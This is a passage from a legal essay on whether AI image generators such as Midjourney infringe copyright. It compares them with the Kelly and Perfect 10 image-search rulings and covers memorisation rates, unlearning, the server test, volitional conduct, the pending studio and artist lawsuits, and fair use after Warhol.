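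| Imagen 4 | Google | 5% |
| Imagen 3 | Google | 6% |
| Nano Banana | Google | 11% |
| DALL-E 3 | OpenAI | 11% |
| GPT Image 1 | OpenAI | 16% |
| Gen-4 Image | Runway | 31% |
| Nova Canvas | Amazon | 37% |
| Titan Image G2 | Amazon | 50% |

The three strictest models refused about 80% of prompts that named their subject, and most of what they let through was logos. They refused descriptions far less often, which suggests that they rely heavily on lists of forbidden names. Every model still produced recognisable material in more than 10% of all attempts.

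Luxi He and colleagues tested safeguards that an operator could add to an image generator. An automatic rewriter that replaced a character's name with a more generic description cut the number of characters drawn from 30 of 50 to 14. Adding a negative prompt, which steers the model away from listed things, with the character's name and typical features cut the number to about four. The images still matched the general request (a plumber, say) about as well as before. However, the method assumes that the operator can work out which character a prompt is likely to produce.

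Checking finished images is also difficult. In *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025), one detector caught 90% of the Spider-Man images, but only 40% of the images it flagged as Spider-Man really were, so an operator using it would block many harmless pictures. Newer detectors are better, but the one Hoag and colleagues chose, the best of 14, still made many mistakes.

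### Which rate a court would need

An ordinary subscriber's chance of getting a near-copy is surely much lower than one in 3,200, because Nasr and colleagues used the captions most likely to produce copies, word for word, and tried each one 500 times. The character studies are biased in a different way, since every prompt was meant to produce a particular character, even when it left out the name. Most people who ask for a picture of a heron will never get Spider-Man, but some subscribers ask for Spider-Man every day. The operators' prompt records would show how many.

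A low rate can still mean many copies. If a million subscribers each made 200 images a month, and one image in 10,000 were a near-copy, they would make 20,000 near-copies a month.

How often a generator copies protected pictures matters more for some legal questions than for others. An owner who sues over a particular output needs only that output, however rare it is. An owner who wants to prove that a company trained on a picture can rely on a copy extracted deliberately, because the effort needed to extract it doesn't weaken it as evidence of training. The market question in fair use depends more on what customers receive and whether they use it in place of the original. Perfect 10 had no such evidence about phone downloads. For secondary liability, the useful figures are how often users infringe in practice and how much infringement a filter would have prevented.

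### Removing a picture from an index and from a model

A search index holds a separate entry for each picture, so an operator can delete one without changing the rest. Arriba had to do this twice for Kelly, because an index lists pictures by address and the same photograph may appear at many addresses. But each entry is easy to remove once found, and the owner can confirm it is gone by searching again.

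A trained model has no separate entry for the heron picture, because every training picture adjusts the same shared numbers. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can isolate and delete what came from one picture. The reliable method is to remove the picture from the training collection and train a new model, which Nasr and colleagues say costs millions of dollars for a large model. Some companies no longer have their full training data, though Midjourney apparently does. Cheaper methods, which adjust the existing model or filter its outputs, make an unwanted image less likely but don't rule it out.

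Retraining would work fairly well for the photographer's heron, since a model that never processed her photograph is unlikely to reproduce it closely. It works much less well for characters. Bogen and colleagues found that CommonCanvas, a model trained on openly licensed pictures, still drew Mickey Mouse, because people's own photographs had included him. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, got SpongeBob from a version of the same model. They describe him as absent from its training data, but the data may have included a few fans' snapshots of him. Removing every such snapshot would mean finding every costume, toy and birthday cake in the collection that shows a character. A filter that blocks Spider-Man must also have learned what Spider-Man looks like.

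Owners also have a harder time confirming that a company has retrained a model without their pictures. Alkhatib and colleagues cite a mathematical result that a company could, in principle, produce a training record that omits a picture and still matches the training of a model that used it.

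## Who makes and shows the copy

When an output reproduces a protected picture or character, the owner still has to show who infringed. A generator's operator might argue that it only directed the user to a picture, as Google does with full-size pictures on other people's sites, or that the user made the copy and the company only supplied the machine. Courts in California use the server test to decide whether a company that directs users to a picture also displays it. Courts generally look for volitional conduct to decide who made a copy.

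### The server test step by step

Judge Matz set out the server test in 2006, and Ikuta adopted it the next year because she thought it matched the wording of the Copyright Act. She put several of the Act's definitions together:

1. The copyright owner has the exclusive right to display the work publicly.
2. To display a work is to show a copy of it, directly or by means of any device or process.
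3. A copy is a material object that holds the work in a form stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it.
4. A server or hard disk that stores a picture file is such an object.
5. A computer's owner therefore displays a picture by putting the stored file on a screen or sending it to someone else's. Someone who stores no file has no copy to show.

By this test Google displays its thumbnail of the heron but not the full-size picture, because it gives the user's browser only the picture's address. Ikuta reasoned that an address is text and that sending one is not the same as showing a copy. Perfect 10 objected that users would think they were still looking at a Google page, since Google's frame surrounded the picture. Ikuta accepted that some might, but copyright law, unlike trademark law, does not protect owners against such confusion.

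She treated the distribution right in the same way. Perfect 10 relied on cases that treated making works available as distributing them, as with users of the file-sharing service Napster. Those users had their own collections to share, but Google had no collection of full-size pictures. Helping people reach infringing pictures could make Google liable only for contributory infringement.

The server test does not help Midjourney, whose computers store every output and send it to the subscriber. If the output copies the heron photograph, Midjourney holds a copy and shows it, just as Google does with a thumbnail. Midjourney could rely on the test only for pictures it doesn't store, for instance if it began answering prompts with links.

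Midjourney could still dispute whether it displays an output "publicly". It clearly does so on its Explore page, but this is less clear when only one subscriber sees the output. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that a cable company did not perform a programme publicly when it played a household's own recording back to that household. The Supreme Court read "publicly" more broadly in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014), but Aereo was sending the same broadcasts to many subscribers, whereas a generator usually makes a different image each time. The dispute probably matters little, because making the output is also reproduction, and a private copy can infringe the reproduction right.

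### Courts outside California

The server test binds the federal court in California that is hearing the studios' case against Midjourney. Its standing elsewhere has been uncertain. In August 2026 a second appeals court, the Fifth Circuit (Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi), reached much the same result by different reasoning in *Emmerich Nwspr v. Particle Media*. The opinion (Higginson, 2026) reviews the earlier cases in detail.

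The Ninth Circuit has kept the server test. In *Hunley v. Instagram* (2023), photographers sued Instagram for letting other websites embed, or in-line link, pictures from its service. The court held that the test depends on how a picture is shown, so it applies outside search engines too. The court applied the test again in December 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling.

Several New York judges have refused to follow the test from the Google ruling. In *Goldman v. Breitbart News Network* (2018), news sites had embedded tweets containing a photograph. The judge thought the Google ruling depended heavily on the facts that Google ran a search engine and that its users chose to click before the full-size picture appeared. Readers of the news sites saw the photograph whether or not they had asked for it. She also found too little support for the test in the statute. A Texas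 judge had drawn a similar distinction in 2017 and doubted that a company must possess a copy to display it. In July 2021 another New York court declined to dismiss a claim over an embedded video, according to the law firm Proskauer.

These rulings threaten publishers more than image search engines. The judge in *Goldman* gave reasons for treating Google differently, so a search engine that shows a full-size picture only after a click could probably avoid liability even in a court that rejects the server test. A generator's operator might argue that typing a prompt is also an active choice, but it differs from a Google user's choice to visit a picture that someone else is storing and sending.

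The Second Circuit has not decided whether embedding a video can infringe copyright. JD Supra's *Embedded Videos* says that Judge Vargas, who held that embedding a video is a public display, was following that court's precedent. This seems to overstate the precedent. In *Richardson v. Townsquare Media*, decided in April 2026, a hip-hop news site had not contested the point in the trial court, and the appeals judges only assumed that embedding could infringe. *We Still Don't Know the Second Circuit's Position on Embedding*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, complains that the uncertainty leaves publishers to fight expensive fair use cases. One of Richardson's two embedding claims failed because someone had uploaded the video to YouTube, whose terms permit embedding, and Richardson did not say that the upload lacked his consent.

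The Fifth Circuit case concerned Emmerich, a publisher of local newspapers, and NewsBreak, an app that collects news from many publications. When a user tapped a story, NewsBreak opened a frame and the user's device loaded the live article from Emmerich's server. The trial judge applied the server test and ruled for NewsBreak. News/Media Alliance (2025) and nine other press organisations asked the appeals court to reverse the ruling. Mass Law Blog's *Is Embedding Someone Else’s Image Copyright Infringement?* (2026) called it the first case to require an appeals court outside the Ninth Circuit to decide the question.

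Higginson agreed with the publishers that the server test has a weak basis in the statute, which requires a copy to be embodied in something for more than a moment but doesn't specify who must possess it. But he reasoned that displaying a work "publicly" means transmitting it to the public, and that a website cannot transmit a work it does not have. He compared NewsBreak to a switchboard operator, who cannot connect a call unless the other person picks up. Emmerich had argued that to "show" means to cause something to be seen, and that NewsBreak's links caused Emmerich's articles to appear. Higginson thought this chain of causes was too long, since the same reasoning would also cover ordinary search engines that list links.

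He called the new rule the "transmit requirement". Under it, a court must find where the transmission starts and then ask whether someone with authority permitted it. He stressed that websites can refuse requests, for example with a paywall or code that blocks embedding. He left open what would happen if an owner had no technical means of refusing. He suggested that a linking site might be secondarily liable if the source is unauthorised, as with the sites that republished Perfect 10's pictures.

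Tushnet (2026), in *5th Circuit puts its own spin on the server test*, doubts that the two appeals courts disagree in practice. She is not neutral, since she had filed a brief supporting NewsBreak for a group of copyright scholars, but Higginson also expected both rules to give similar results. In *Victory*, Gullo and McSherry (2026) welcome the ruling on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

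The operator of an image generator is in at least as weak a legal position under the Fifth Circuit's rule as under the server test, because its own computers start the transmission of an output and the owner of the copied picture has no part in it. The photographer, who can set her site to refuse Google's request for the heron picture, receives no request when Midjourney generates a heron picture.

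### Whose act makes the copy

A company can store a file on its own computers and send it to users without being the direct infringer. Ikuta left this possibility open in her sixth footnote, where she wrote that because Google "initiates and controls" the storage and communication of thumbnails, she did not need to consider a company that passively runs a bulletin board on which users post infringing works. Much of the dispute over outputs is about whether a generator's operator is more like Google or the owner of the bulletin board.

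The requirement of volitional conduct grew out of a 1995 California case about Netcom, an internet access provider. The judge thought it made no sense to hold countless companies liable merely for running systems that the internet depends on. The Fifth Circuit adopted the requirement in 2017, when it held that the owner of a web forum had not directly infringed by hosting pictures its users had posted. "Volitional" is slightly misleading, since a direct infringer need not intend to infringe or even know that a work is protected. The copyright owner has to show that the defendant's own conduct caused the copying in some meaningful way.

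The provider's strongest argument is that its service works like a photocopier in a shop. A shop that lets customers use its copier does not make their copies, even though it owns the machine and charges for its use. In *Cartoon Network*, the Second Circuit extended this reasoning to Cablevision, a cable company that let customers record programmes on its central computers and play them back at home. The court held that the customer made the recording, because the system automatically obeyed the customer's command. It contrasted this with a shop where an employee operates the copier at a customer's request.

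Midjourney could argue that the subscriber, rather than the company, makes the copy on its GPUs. Nobody at the company reads a prompt and decides to draw Darth Vader. The subscriber chooses the subject, starts the process and decides which images to keep, and the software runs the same way whether or not the prompt mentions Vader.

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017) is also useful to Midjourney because it binds the court in California. Giganews sold subscriptions to Usenet, an old system of message boards, and kept users' posts on its own servers, including some that contained Perfect 10's pictures. The judges held that Giganews was not the direct cause of the copying because its system stored and delivered files automatically when users asked. They also rejected the argument that the Supreme Court's *Aereo* decision had abolished the volitional conduct requirement.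 Giganews was therefore not a direct infringer, even though it stored the pictures and charged for subscriptions.

The copyright owners' best argument is that an image generator supplies the copied material itself, while photocopiers and message boards hold only what users put in them. A customer brings a page to the copier, and a Usenet user uploads a file. A Midjourney subscriber can type just "Darth Vader", and the model adds the helmet, cape and breathing apparatus. The company chose to collect the pictures from which the model learned these details, and it trained the model and runs it.

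The recorder case offers some support for this distinction. The judges noted that Cablevision chose which channels to carry but not the individual programmes on them, and that it had more control over its video-on-demand service because it selected the programmes itself. Justice Scalia's dissent in *Aereo* drew a similar line. He wrote that video-on-demand services respond automatically to their users, but because they choose the content, they infringe directly if they lack permission.

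The majority in *Aereo* did not directly discuss volitional conduct. Aereo used antennas and servers to pick up television broadcasts, saved a separate copy in each subscriber's folder and streamed it to that subscriber. It argued that its subscribers, not Aereo, performed the programmes. The majority disagreed, mainly because Aereo closely resembled the cable systems that Congress had meant to cover in 1976, and said that other technologies might need a different analysis. A studio can cite *Aereo* to show that using automatic equipment is not a complete defence, but a generator does not much resemble a cable system.

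Copyright owners have better support in *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), also from the Ninth Circuit. The court required evidence that a website had exercised control beyond its general operation, selected material, or instigated the copying before holding it directly liable. Zillow was not directly liable for photographs that estate agents and others had supplied for its property listings. But in a separate home design section, it was directly liable for nearly 4,000 photographs that its moderators had chosen and tagged so that users could search them.

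| Service | Who chose the work | Who supplied the work | Who directly infringed, absent a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photocopier in a shop | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Cablevision's recorder | Customer | Cablevision's channels | Not Cablevision |
| Giganews | User | User who posted it | Not Giganews |
| Zillow's property listings | Agents and others | Agents and others | Not Zillow |
| Zillow's tagged photographs | Zillow's moderators | Photographs on Zillow's servers | Zillow |
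| Google's thumbnails | Google's crawler | Other websites | Google |
| Generator, character named | User | The trained model | Undecided |
| Generator, character not named | The trained model | The trained model | Undecided |

Google's thumbnails are probably the copyright owners' most useful comparison. Google's software collects pictures without anyone selecting them, and a user's query triggers the display, yet Judge Ikuta treated Google as the one in control. A generator's operator can answer that Google never disputed storing and sending the thumbnails, so Ikuta's one sentence in a footnote is weak authority on who caused the copying. The operator can add that Google made each thumbnail before anyone searched, while a generator's output does not exist until a user asks for it.

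### Two prompts

Suppose a subscriber types "Darth Vader walking on a beach". She chose a particular character, probably knows that someone owns him, and got the picture she wanted. The provider's case is strongest here, and a judge who followed *Cartoon Network* closely could find that she made the copy. She didn't supply Vader's appearance, but Cablevision's customers didn't supply their programmes either. The studios would have to persuade the judge that collecting training pictures is more like choosing programmes than choosing channels. Midjourney crawled the web for billions of images, which sounds like choosing channels, but it also built a machine to produce pictures from them, whereas Cablevision only recorded what was passing through.

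Another subscriber types "classic comic book superhero battle". Warner Bros. alleged in its 2025 complaint that this prompt produced Superman, Batman and other DC Comics heroes. The subscriber chose only a genre, and the model supplied the particular copyrighted characters. He might have been just as happy with an invented hero, so it is hard to call him the direct cause of a copy of Batman.

Midjourney could reply that its staff didn't choose Batman either. If a judge accepted that, and also decided that the subscriber was not responsible, the law would treat the copy as having no maker, and the studios would have no claim for direct or secondary liability. Most judges would probably resist this result and treat the company that built and runs the model as the cause. Operators also could not call such outputs rare accidents, because the models that Hoag and colleagues tested often drew protected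 subjects that the prompt described but did not name.

Many real prompts fall between these two cases. A user who writes sixty words about a plumber with a moustache and a red cap has chosen Mario without naming him. A user who uploads a picture and asks for a variation has supplied the work, as a customer does at a photocopier. An operator whose software expands a short prompt before generating the image has contributed some of the instructions itself. A court may therefore have to decide prompt by prompt who made the copy, which would be awkward in a case about millions of images.

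The Fifth Circuit mentioned another way to think about volition, from the law professor Robert Denicola, which is to ask whether the system's owner could prevent the infringement without monitoring what other people do. A web forum's owner cannot, because users decide what to post. The operator of an image generator can leave pictures out of training or check each image before delivering it. Neither works perfectly, especially for characters, but both are controls over the operator's own system.

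None of this affects the training copies, which Midjourney's own software made before any subscriber typed a prompt. Midjourney's main defence for those copies is fair use.

### The artists' case against Stability AI, Midjourney and others

If a trained model contains copies of pictures, a generator's operator holds copies before anyone types a prompt, much as Google holds thumbnails before anyone searches. Ten artists have made this argument in a class action that predates the studios' suits. The most detailed ruling on direct infringement in that case so far is the Northern District of California's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024).

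The artists sued Stability AI and Runway, which they say trained versions of Stable Diffusion, along with Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt. In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed nearly everything, leaving only the claim that Stability had copied pictures for training. The artists then rewrote their complaint, and in 2024 Orrick let direct infringement claims proceed against Midjourney, Runway and DeviantArt as well. The artists had three theories:

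- **Training.** The companies copied the artists' pictures in order to train their models. The artists alleged that LAION-5B, the best-known training collection, contains only the addresses of about five billion pictures, so anyone who trains on it has to download the pictures first. The collection is therefore rather like Google's in-line links, while the company that uses it makes real copies. Runway did not ask Orrick to dismiss this claim.
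- **The model.** The trained model is itself an infringing copy of their pictures, or a derivative work made from them.
- **Distribution.** Handing out the model amounts to handing out the pictures.

Stability and Runway objected that a model contains only numbers, not pictures. Orrick answered that a work might be fixed in a model as "algorithmic or mathematical representations", and that storing it in a different medium did not defeat the claim at that stage. The artists relied partly on a remark by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. They also cited the study that had extracted near-copies from Stable Diffusion. DeviantArt pointed out that the study had found few near-copies, but Orrick refused to end the case on that basis because the artists disputed what the sample showed.

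Midjourney argued that each artist had to identify particular registered works that it had used for training. Orrick did not require this, because the training collections were so large and outsiders could know so little about them. He found it enough that the artists plausibly alleged that their works were in the LAION collections, that Midjourney had trained on those collections, and that prompts containing their names produced similar images.

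DeviantArt ran Stable Diffusion for its users but had not trained any model itself. It warned that, under the artists' theory, the millions of people who had downloaded the software would be infringers. Judge Orrick still let the claim proceed, leaving how the model works and any fair use defence for the evidence stage.

The model theory would matter most to a company like DeviantArt, because it has no training copies of its own, and less to Midjourney, which admits that it collected images and trained on them. The theory would also apply to a company that gives a model away. When people run Stable Diffusion on their own computers, Stability AI neither makes nor sends the outputs, so a copyright owner who wants to hold it directly liable has to rely on the training or on the model itself. A company that offers its model as an online service is more exposed because it also makes and delivers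 outputs on its own machines.

Orrick had to assume that the artists' factual allegations were true, so he did not find that Stable Diffusion contains their pictures. He left that question to summary judgment, along with whether the artists would have to choose between their theories. A 2025 schedule put the trial in 2027.

### The studios' suits against Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in federal court in Los Angeles in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. The court later consolidated the two cases. The studios own many of the best-known characters in film and television, so copies of their work are easier to recognise than copies of most artists' work. They also gave the court examples of specific prompts and the resulting images.

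Disney and Universal's main claim is direct infringement. They say that Midjourney copied their works to train its models, and that its outputs reproduce, adapt, display and distribute those works. Their comparison of Midjourney to a vending machine is an argument about volition. Unlike the owner of a photocopier, who does not know what customers will copy, the owner of a vending machine decides what to stock, although the customer still presses the button.

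The studios also argue that if the court decides subscribers make the outputs, then the subscribers are direct infringers and Midjourney is secondarily liable for their copying. Federal procedure allows claimants to plead alternative positions like these.

Midjourney denied infringing, and its main defence is fair use. On outputs, it stressed the role of its subscribers, whose terms of service forbid infringement, and argued that people have lawful reasons to make pictures of famous characters, such as fan art and social commentary. This argument concerns what subscribers do with the images, and it would answer a claim over the prompt "Darth Vader walking on a beach" better than one over a prompt for a generic superhero battle.

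In autumn 2026 the studios and Midjourney were still gathering evidence. PayAuthors reports that in November 2025 Midjourney chose to answer a question about its training by producing records. Federal rules allow this when both sides can find the answer in the records about equally easily. The September 2026 order on training data put that choice into effect. Midjourney must list everything it hands over, and a named person whom the studios can question must swear that nothing was left out. The two sides share the cost.

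These records could help with both parts of the direct claim. They should show whether Midjourney copied the studios' pictures. If they also show that Midjourney's staff or contractors wrote captions pairing Batman's name with his picture, the studios could compare those captions with the tags that Zillow's moderators added. Captions taken automatically from the web would help the studios less, since no one at Midjourney would have picked out the character.

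The magistrate judge also ordered the studios to hand over some information about their own use of AI, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. Midjourney has a pending motion against the contributory infringement claim but not the direct claims, which the motion makes more important. If Judge John Kronstadt grants it and later decides that subscribers make the outputs, the studios will have lost one of their main ways of holding Midjourney responsible for those images.

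## Whether a generator's purpose differs from the original's as a search engine's does

Arriba and Google won on fair use largely because helping people find pictures is a different purpose from entertaining them. Midjourney needs a purpose that differs as much. It copies pictures for training and may copy them again in an output. The comparison with search fits the training copies much better, because nobody outside the company looks at them, while an output is made to be looked at.

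### How the Supreme Court compares purposes

In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a portrait of the musician Prince that Andy Warhol had based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine publisher. The justices examined only that licence and gave no opinion on whether Warhol had been entitled to make the portrait. They held that the purpose factor favoured Goldsmith, even though the portrait looked quite different from her photograph, because she and the foundation had both sold pictures of Prince to magazines to illustrate stories about him.

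The two sides in the AI cases emphasise different passages from the ruling. The Copyright Alliance (2025), which represents creators and the companies that own their work, stresses that a copier needs a "particularly compelling justification" if the copying is commercial and has much the same purpose as the original. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes the justices as accepting copying that is "reasonably necessary to achieve the user's new purpose".

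The justices also said that the same copying may be fair for one purpose but not for another, so a judge must first decide which use to examine. This is hard to do for generators, because one training copy of the heron contributes very slightly to millions of later pictures.

### Training as a kind of indexing

No customer sees the copy that Midjourney makes when it trains on the heron photograph. The law professor Matthew Sag calls this sort of copying "non-expressive use". In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2023), he traced the idea through cases on search engines, plagiarism detectors and reverse engineering (taking software apart to learn how it works). In Sag's view, judges allowed this copying because copyright protects expression, not facts, ideas or methods. A company that copies a work only to reach the unprotected parts has not passed the author's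 expression on to anyone.

The closest precedent is probably *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), from the Second Circuit. Google had scanned millions of library books without permission so that people could search their text. A search could show up to three "snippets" of three lines each. The court held that the search tool and the snippets were both fair use. It decided whether the scanning was transformative by looking at what Google built with the scans, not at the scanning alone.

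In June 2025 Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California reached a similar result for a language model, which learns from text to produce text. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, for training on their books. Alsup called the training "spectacularly" transformative and thought it "unthinkable" to charge people each time they drew on a book to write something new. But according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025), he did not excuse Anthropic for downloading pirated books to build a general library.

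The U.S. Department of Justice also argued that training serves a different purpose from the original work in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed on 1 September in the New York litigation against OpenAI. It said that an article exists to inform or entertain a reader, while a training copy helps to build an interactive model. The Department asked the court to judge each stage separately and to exclude possible outputs from its analysis of training.

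These arguments apply reasonably well to images. If Midjourney describes its model accurately, the model takes only general features from a photograph, such as how light falls on a grey heron at dawn, which nobody owns. Midjourney's training copies are also more private than Google's thumbnails, which anyone could see. A company may be able to prove its purpose, too. OpenAI points out that it tests its language models mainly on text it kept out of training, which would make little sense if the models were meant to store books. An image company that removed duplicate pictures before training could make a similar argument.

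### The reply: training is a step towards making pictures

The Copyright Alliance answers that "training" describes the purpose too narrowly, and it cites *Kelly* as support. Arriba shrank photographs, and the judges asked what the small pictures did on the results page, not what shrinking was for. The Alliance wants courts to treat training the same way, as a step towards outputs that often serve the same purpose as the works copied. Publishers' groups took this position in August 2026 in another lawsuit over language models, according to STM, an association of scholarly publishers.

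An index depends on the works it lists. If the photographer takes down her heron photo and every other copy disappears, Google's thumbnail points to nothing. Midjourney's model would work just as well if every picture it trained on vanished from the web, and its subscribers have no reason to know that those pictures existed.

The AI companies seem to define the use as broadly or narrowly as suits them. OpenAI argues that downloading books and training on them were a single use, so the good purpose of training excuses the downloading. The Justice Department argues that training and outputs are separate uses, so bad outputs cannot count against the training. These positions are hard to reconcile, but *Authors Guild* comes close to combining them. The Second Circuit judged the scans by the products they led to, then examined each product separately. Under that method, a generator's training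 copies would have the same purpose as the model's ordinary outputs.

Sag reaches a similar conclusion. In the 2023 testimony, Sag said that non-expressive use no longer justifies training if ordinary, foreseeable use of the model produces infringing material, and saw no obvious alternative argument outside non-commercial research. In September 2026, Sag agreed with most of the government's statement but found its separation of training from outputs "a little bit too categorical". Sag imagined a company training a model only on the Harry Potter novels, with the model reliably writing stories that closely copied J.K. Rowling's characters and plots. Sag wrote that it would be artificial to claim that those stories are no evidence of why the company copied the books. A few passages that someone extracts under abnormal conditions are much weaker evidence.

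The defence of training depends partly on how often a model reproduces protected material in normal use. The evidence on text favours OpenAI. Its expert found verbatim or nearly verbatim passages from the books in the lawsuit in about 14 of 20 million sampled chats (0.00007%). The plaintiffs' expert, using a different method, found a rate of 0.00003%.

Nobody has published a comparable figure for Midjourney. Hoag and colleagues' much higher rates come from prompts meant to produce protected subjects, whereas OpenAI's expert counted ordinary conversations. A picture of Darth Vader in a new scene also counts as reproduction in the image studies, but a chat that put one of George R.R. Martin's characters into a new scene would not count as verbatim text, which is what OpenAI's expert measured.

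Still, there is a reason to expect image models to do worse, which Sag calls the Snoopy problem. A model trained on a million photographs of herons learns what the photographs have in common, which no single photographer owns, but a model trained on thousands of pictures of Snoopy learns the character itself, which is the cartoonist's copyrighted expression. I expect non-expressive use to protect the copying of heron photographs considerably better than the copying of film stills and comic books, even within the same training run.

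ChatGPT's makers can also point to its range of uses. The Justice Department mentions editing an email, translating a text and writing a skit, and novels rarely serve a purpose like editing an email. An image generator has a narrower range. It makes pictures, and it learned to make them from pictures. The government's list of AI's benefits includes a small publisher who uses it to illustrate an article instead of paying a photographer or buying a licence. But illustrating magazine articles was the purpose that Goldsmith's photograph and Warhol's portrait shared.

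A generator's operator can reply that "making pictures" describes the purpose too broadly. In *Warhol* the justices defined the shared purpose as selling pictures of Prince for stories about Prince, not as commercial licensing in general, and the portrait before them copied the photograph. At that level of detail, a heron photograph used in training shares its purpose with some of the model's outputs, such as a heron picture for an article about herons, but most outputs have nothing to do with herons. Ordinary training will probably seem fairly transformative to a judge who compares purposes this closely, but not to one who asks only whether the inputs and outputs are both pictures.

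### How each side uses *Kelly* and *Perfect 10*

OpenAI cites *Kelly* once and *Perfect 10* twice, but relies throughout on *Authors Guild*, a Second Circuit ruling that binds the New York judge hearing its case. The studios are suing Midjourney in California, where *Kelly* and *Perfect 10* are binding and *Authors Guild* is only persuasive. Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress (2026), the latter a technology industry group, cited both image search rulings in support of the defendants in a California case over language models.

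In October 2026 the Copyright Alliance filed a brief for the authors and publishers suing OpenAI, with a separate section on the image search cases. The Alliance argues that those cases are distinguishable and that *Warhol* has significantly undermined the older rulings AI companies rely on. It had made the argument at length in its April 2025 brief against Meta.

| Point | OpenAI | Copyright Alliance |
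|---|---|---|
| Replacing the original | Thumbnails did not replace full-size pictures, and ChatGPT does not replace books | Thumbnails had no artistic use, while outputs often serve the same purpose as the works copied |
| New purpose | A new technology may copy whole works if it does not deliver them to the public | Search engines copied works to help people find them, and AI companies copy works to make more of the same kind |
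| Where the copies came from | Google's thumbnails came from infringing websites, and its purpose still counted in its favour | Knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against fair use |
| Effect of *Warhol* | The justices still accept copying that serves a new purpose | A transformative purpose no longer settles the case |

OpenAI is right about what Ikuta held on the origin of the copies, but her footnote on good faith weakens its comparison with Google. Google's crawler picked up the infringing copies incidentally while indexing the web. OpenAI used text from Library Genesis, a collection of pirated books, to train two of its early models. Midjourney says it collected publicly available images from the web, which seems closer to what Google did.

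The Alliance fairly points out that judges decided the search cases in a period when a finding of transformative use strongly favored defendants. It cites a 2011 study by the law professor Neil Netanel, who found that defendants won every case from 2006 to 2010 in which the court called the use transformative. After *Warhol*, a court has to weigh transformative use against commercial purpose and the other factors. The Alliance concludes that rulings from 1994 to 2023 that depended on transformative use, including *Kelly* and *Perfect 10*, no longer reflect the law.

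That goes too far for *Kelly*. The judges there found that searching for a landscape photograph differs from enjoying one, and they separately found no harm to Kelly's market. A court could write the same opinion today. *Perfect 10* is more vulnerable, because purpose was the only factor in Google's favour and Ikuta let it outweigh Google's commercial interest. But she compared the purposes of the two copies, as the justices did in *Warhol*, and Google's thumbnails had a different purpose from Perfect 10's nudes. A 2025 Second Circuit ruling by Judge Pierre Leval, who wrote the *Authors Guild* opinion, still lists providing a valuable service without making the copy available to the public among the justifications for copying.

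*Warhol* does more to weaken the argument that a copy is transformative because it looks new. The search engines never needed that argument, but a generator's operator may want to make it about outputs.

### The Copyright Office and the judges

The U.S. Copyright Office published a "pre-publication version" of its report on AI training on 9 May 2025. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025) quotes the Office's view that training a general model on a large and varied collection "will often be transformative". But according to Mondaq's *US Copyright Office Issues Pre-Publication Version of Report Regarding Generative AI Training*, the Office thought fairness would depend on which works a company used, where it got them, for what purpose, and what controls it placed on outputs. The Office refused to predict the result of any particular case.

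The mention of output controls matters for the comparison with search because it means the Office, unlike the Justice Department, would consider what happens after training when judging the training. A company that blocked its generator from outputting copies would be in a better position than one that trained on the same web pictures without doing so.

It is unclear how much weight the report carries. The Trump administration dismissed the Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Office, the day before publication, and reportedly dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, the day after. No final version had appeared by that July, according to HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report on Generative AI* (2025). In its 2026 statement to the New York court, the Justice Department said the report's view of market harm deserved no deference and called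 the reasoning "threadbare", though judges may still find the report persuasive.

Two days after *Bartz*, another California judge also found training on books highly transformative, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, though he had more doubts about its effect on the market. Both rulings concerned text. In September 2026, however, the Third Circuit held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) that training a legal search tool on a rival's summaries of judicial opinions was not fair use. The tool pointed lawyers to existing opinions and generated nothing, so calling a product a search engine does not guarantee a different purpose.

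The next major ruling may come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York. In early September, OpenAI, Microsoft and the New York Times all asked him to decide their case without a trial, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, gave 6 November as the deadline for the last briefs. The studios' case against Midjourney has not reached that stage.

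### Whether an output can be a pointer

Many outputs need no fair use defence because they copy nobody's expression. If Midjourney generates a heron that resembles no particular photograph, any claim has to be based on the training. Fair use matters for outputs that reproduce a protected picture or character.

A generated picture of Darth Vader on a beach is very hard to describe as a pointer because, unlike a thumbnail, it has no source page to lead to. It may remind viewers of the films, but so may a poster, and a poster seller needs a licence. A search engine's user looks at a thumbnail to decide whether to visit the page it came from, while a Midjourney subscriber already has what they wanted when the picture arrives.

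The companies sometimes advertise this difference. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) reports that news publishers in the New York litigation quote Microsoft's lead lawyer as saying that chatbots are designed to answer a question instead of "just giving you a series of links". The lawyer was talking about text, and a text answer may contain only facts, which anyone can repeat. A similar remark would do more harm to an image company, because the picture it delivers in place of a link is itself the kind of work that copyright protects.

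Midjourney apparently still has its training pictures, so it could search them for the closest match to each output and show a link to that match beside the output. Somepalli and colleagues ran roughly that kind of search on 12 million pictures. A link would help the photographer a little, and it might help Midjourney show good faith. But the *Kelly* judges excused the copy because users needed it to find the original, and here the link would be an extra attached to a picture that subscribers already want for its own sake.

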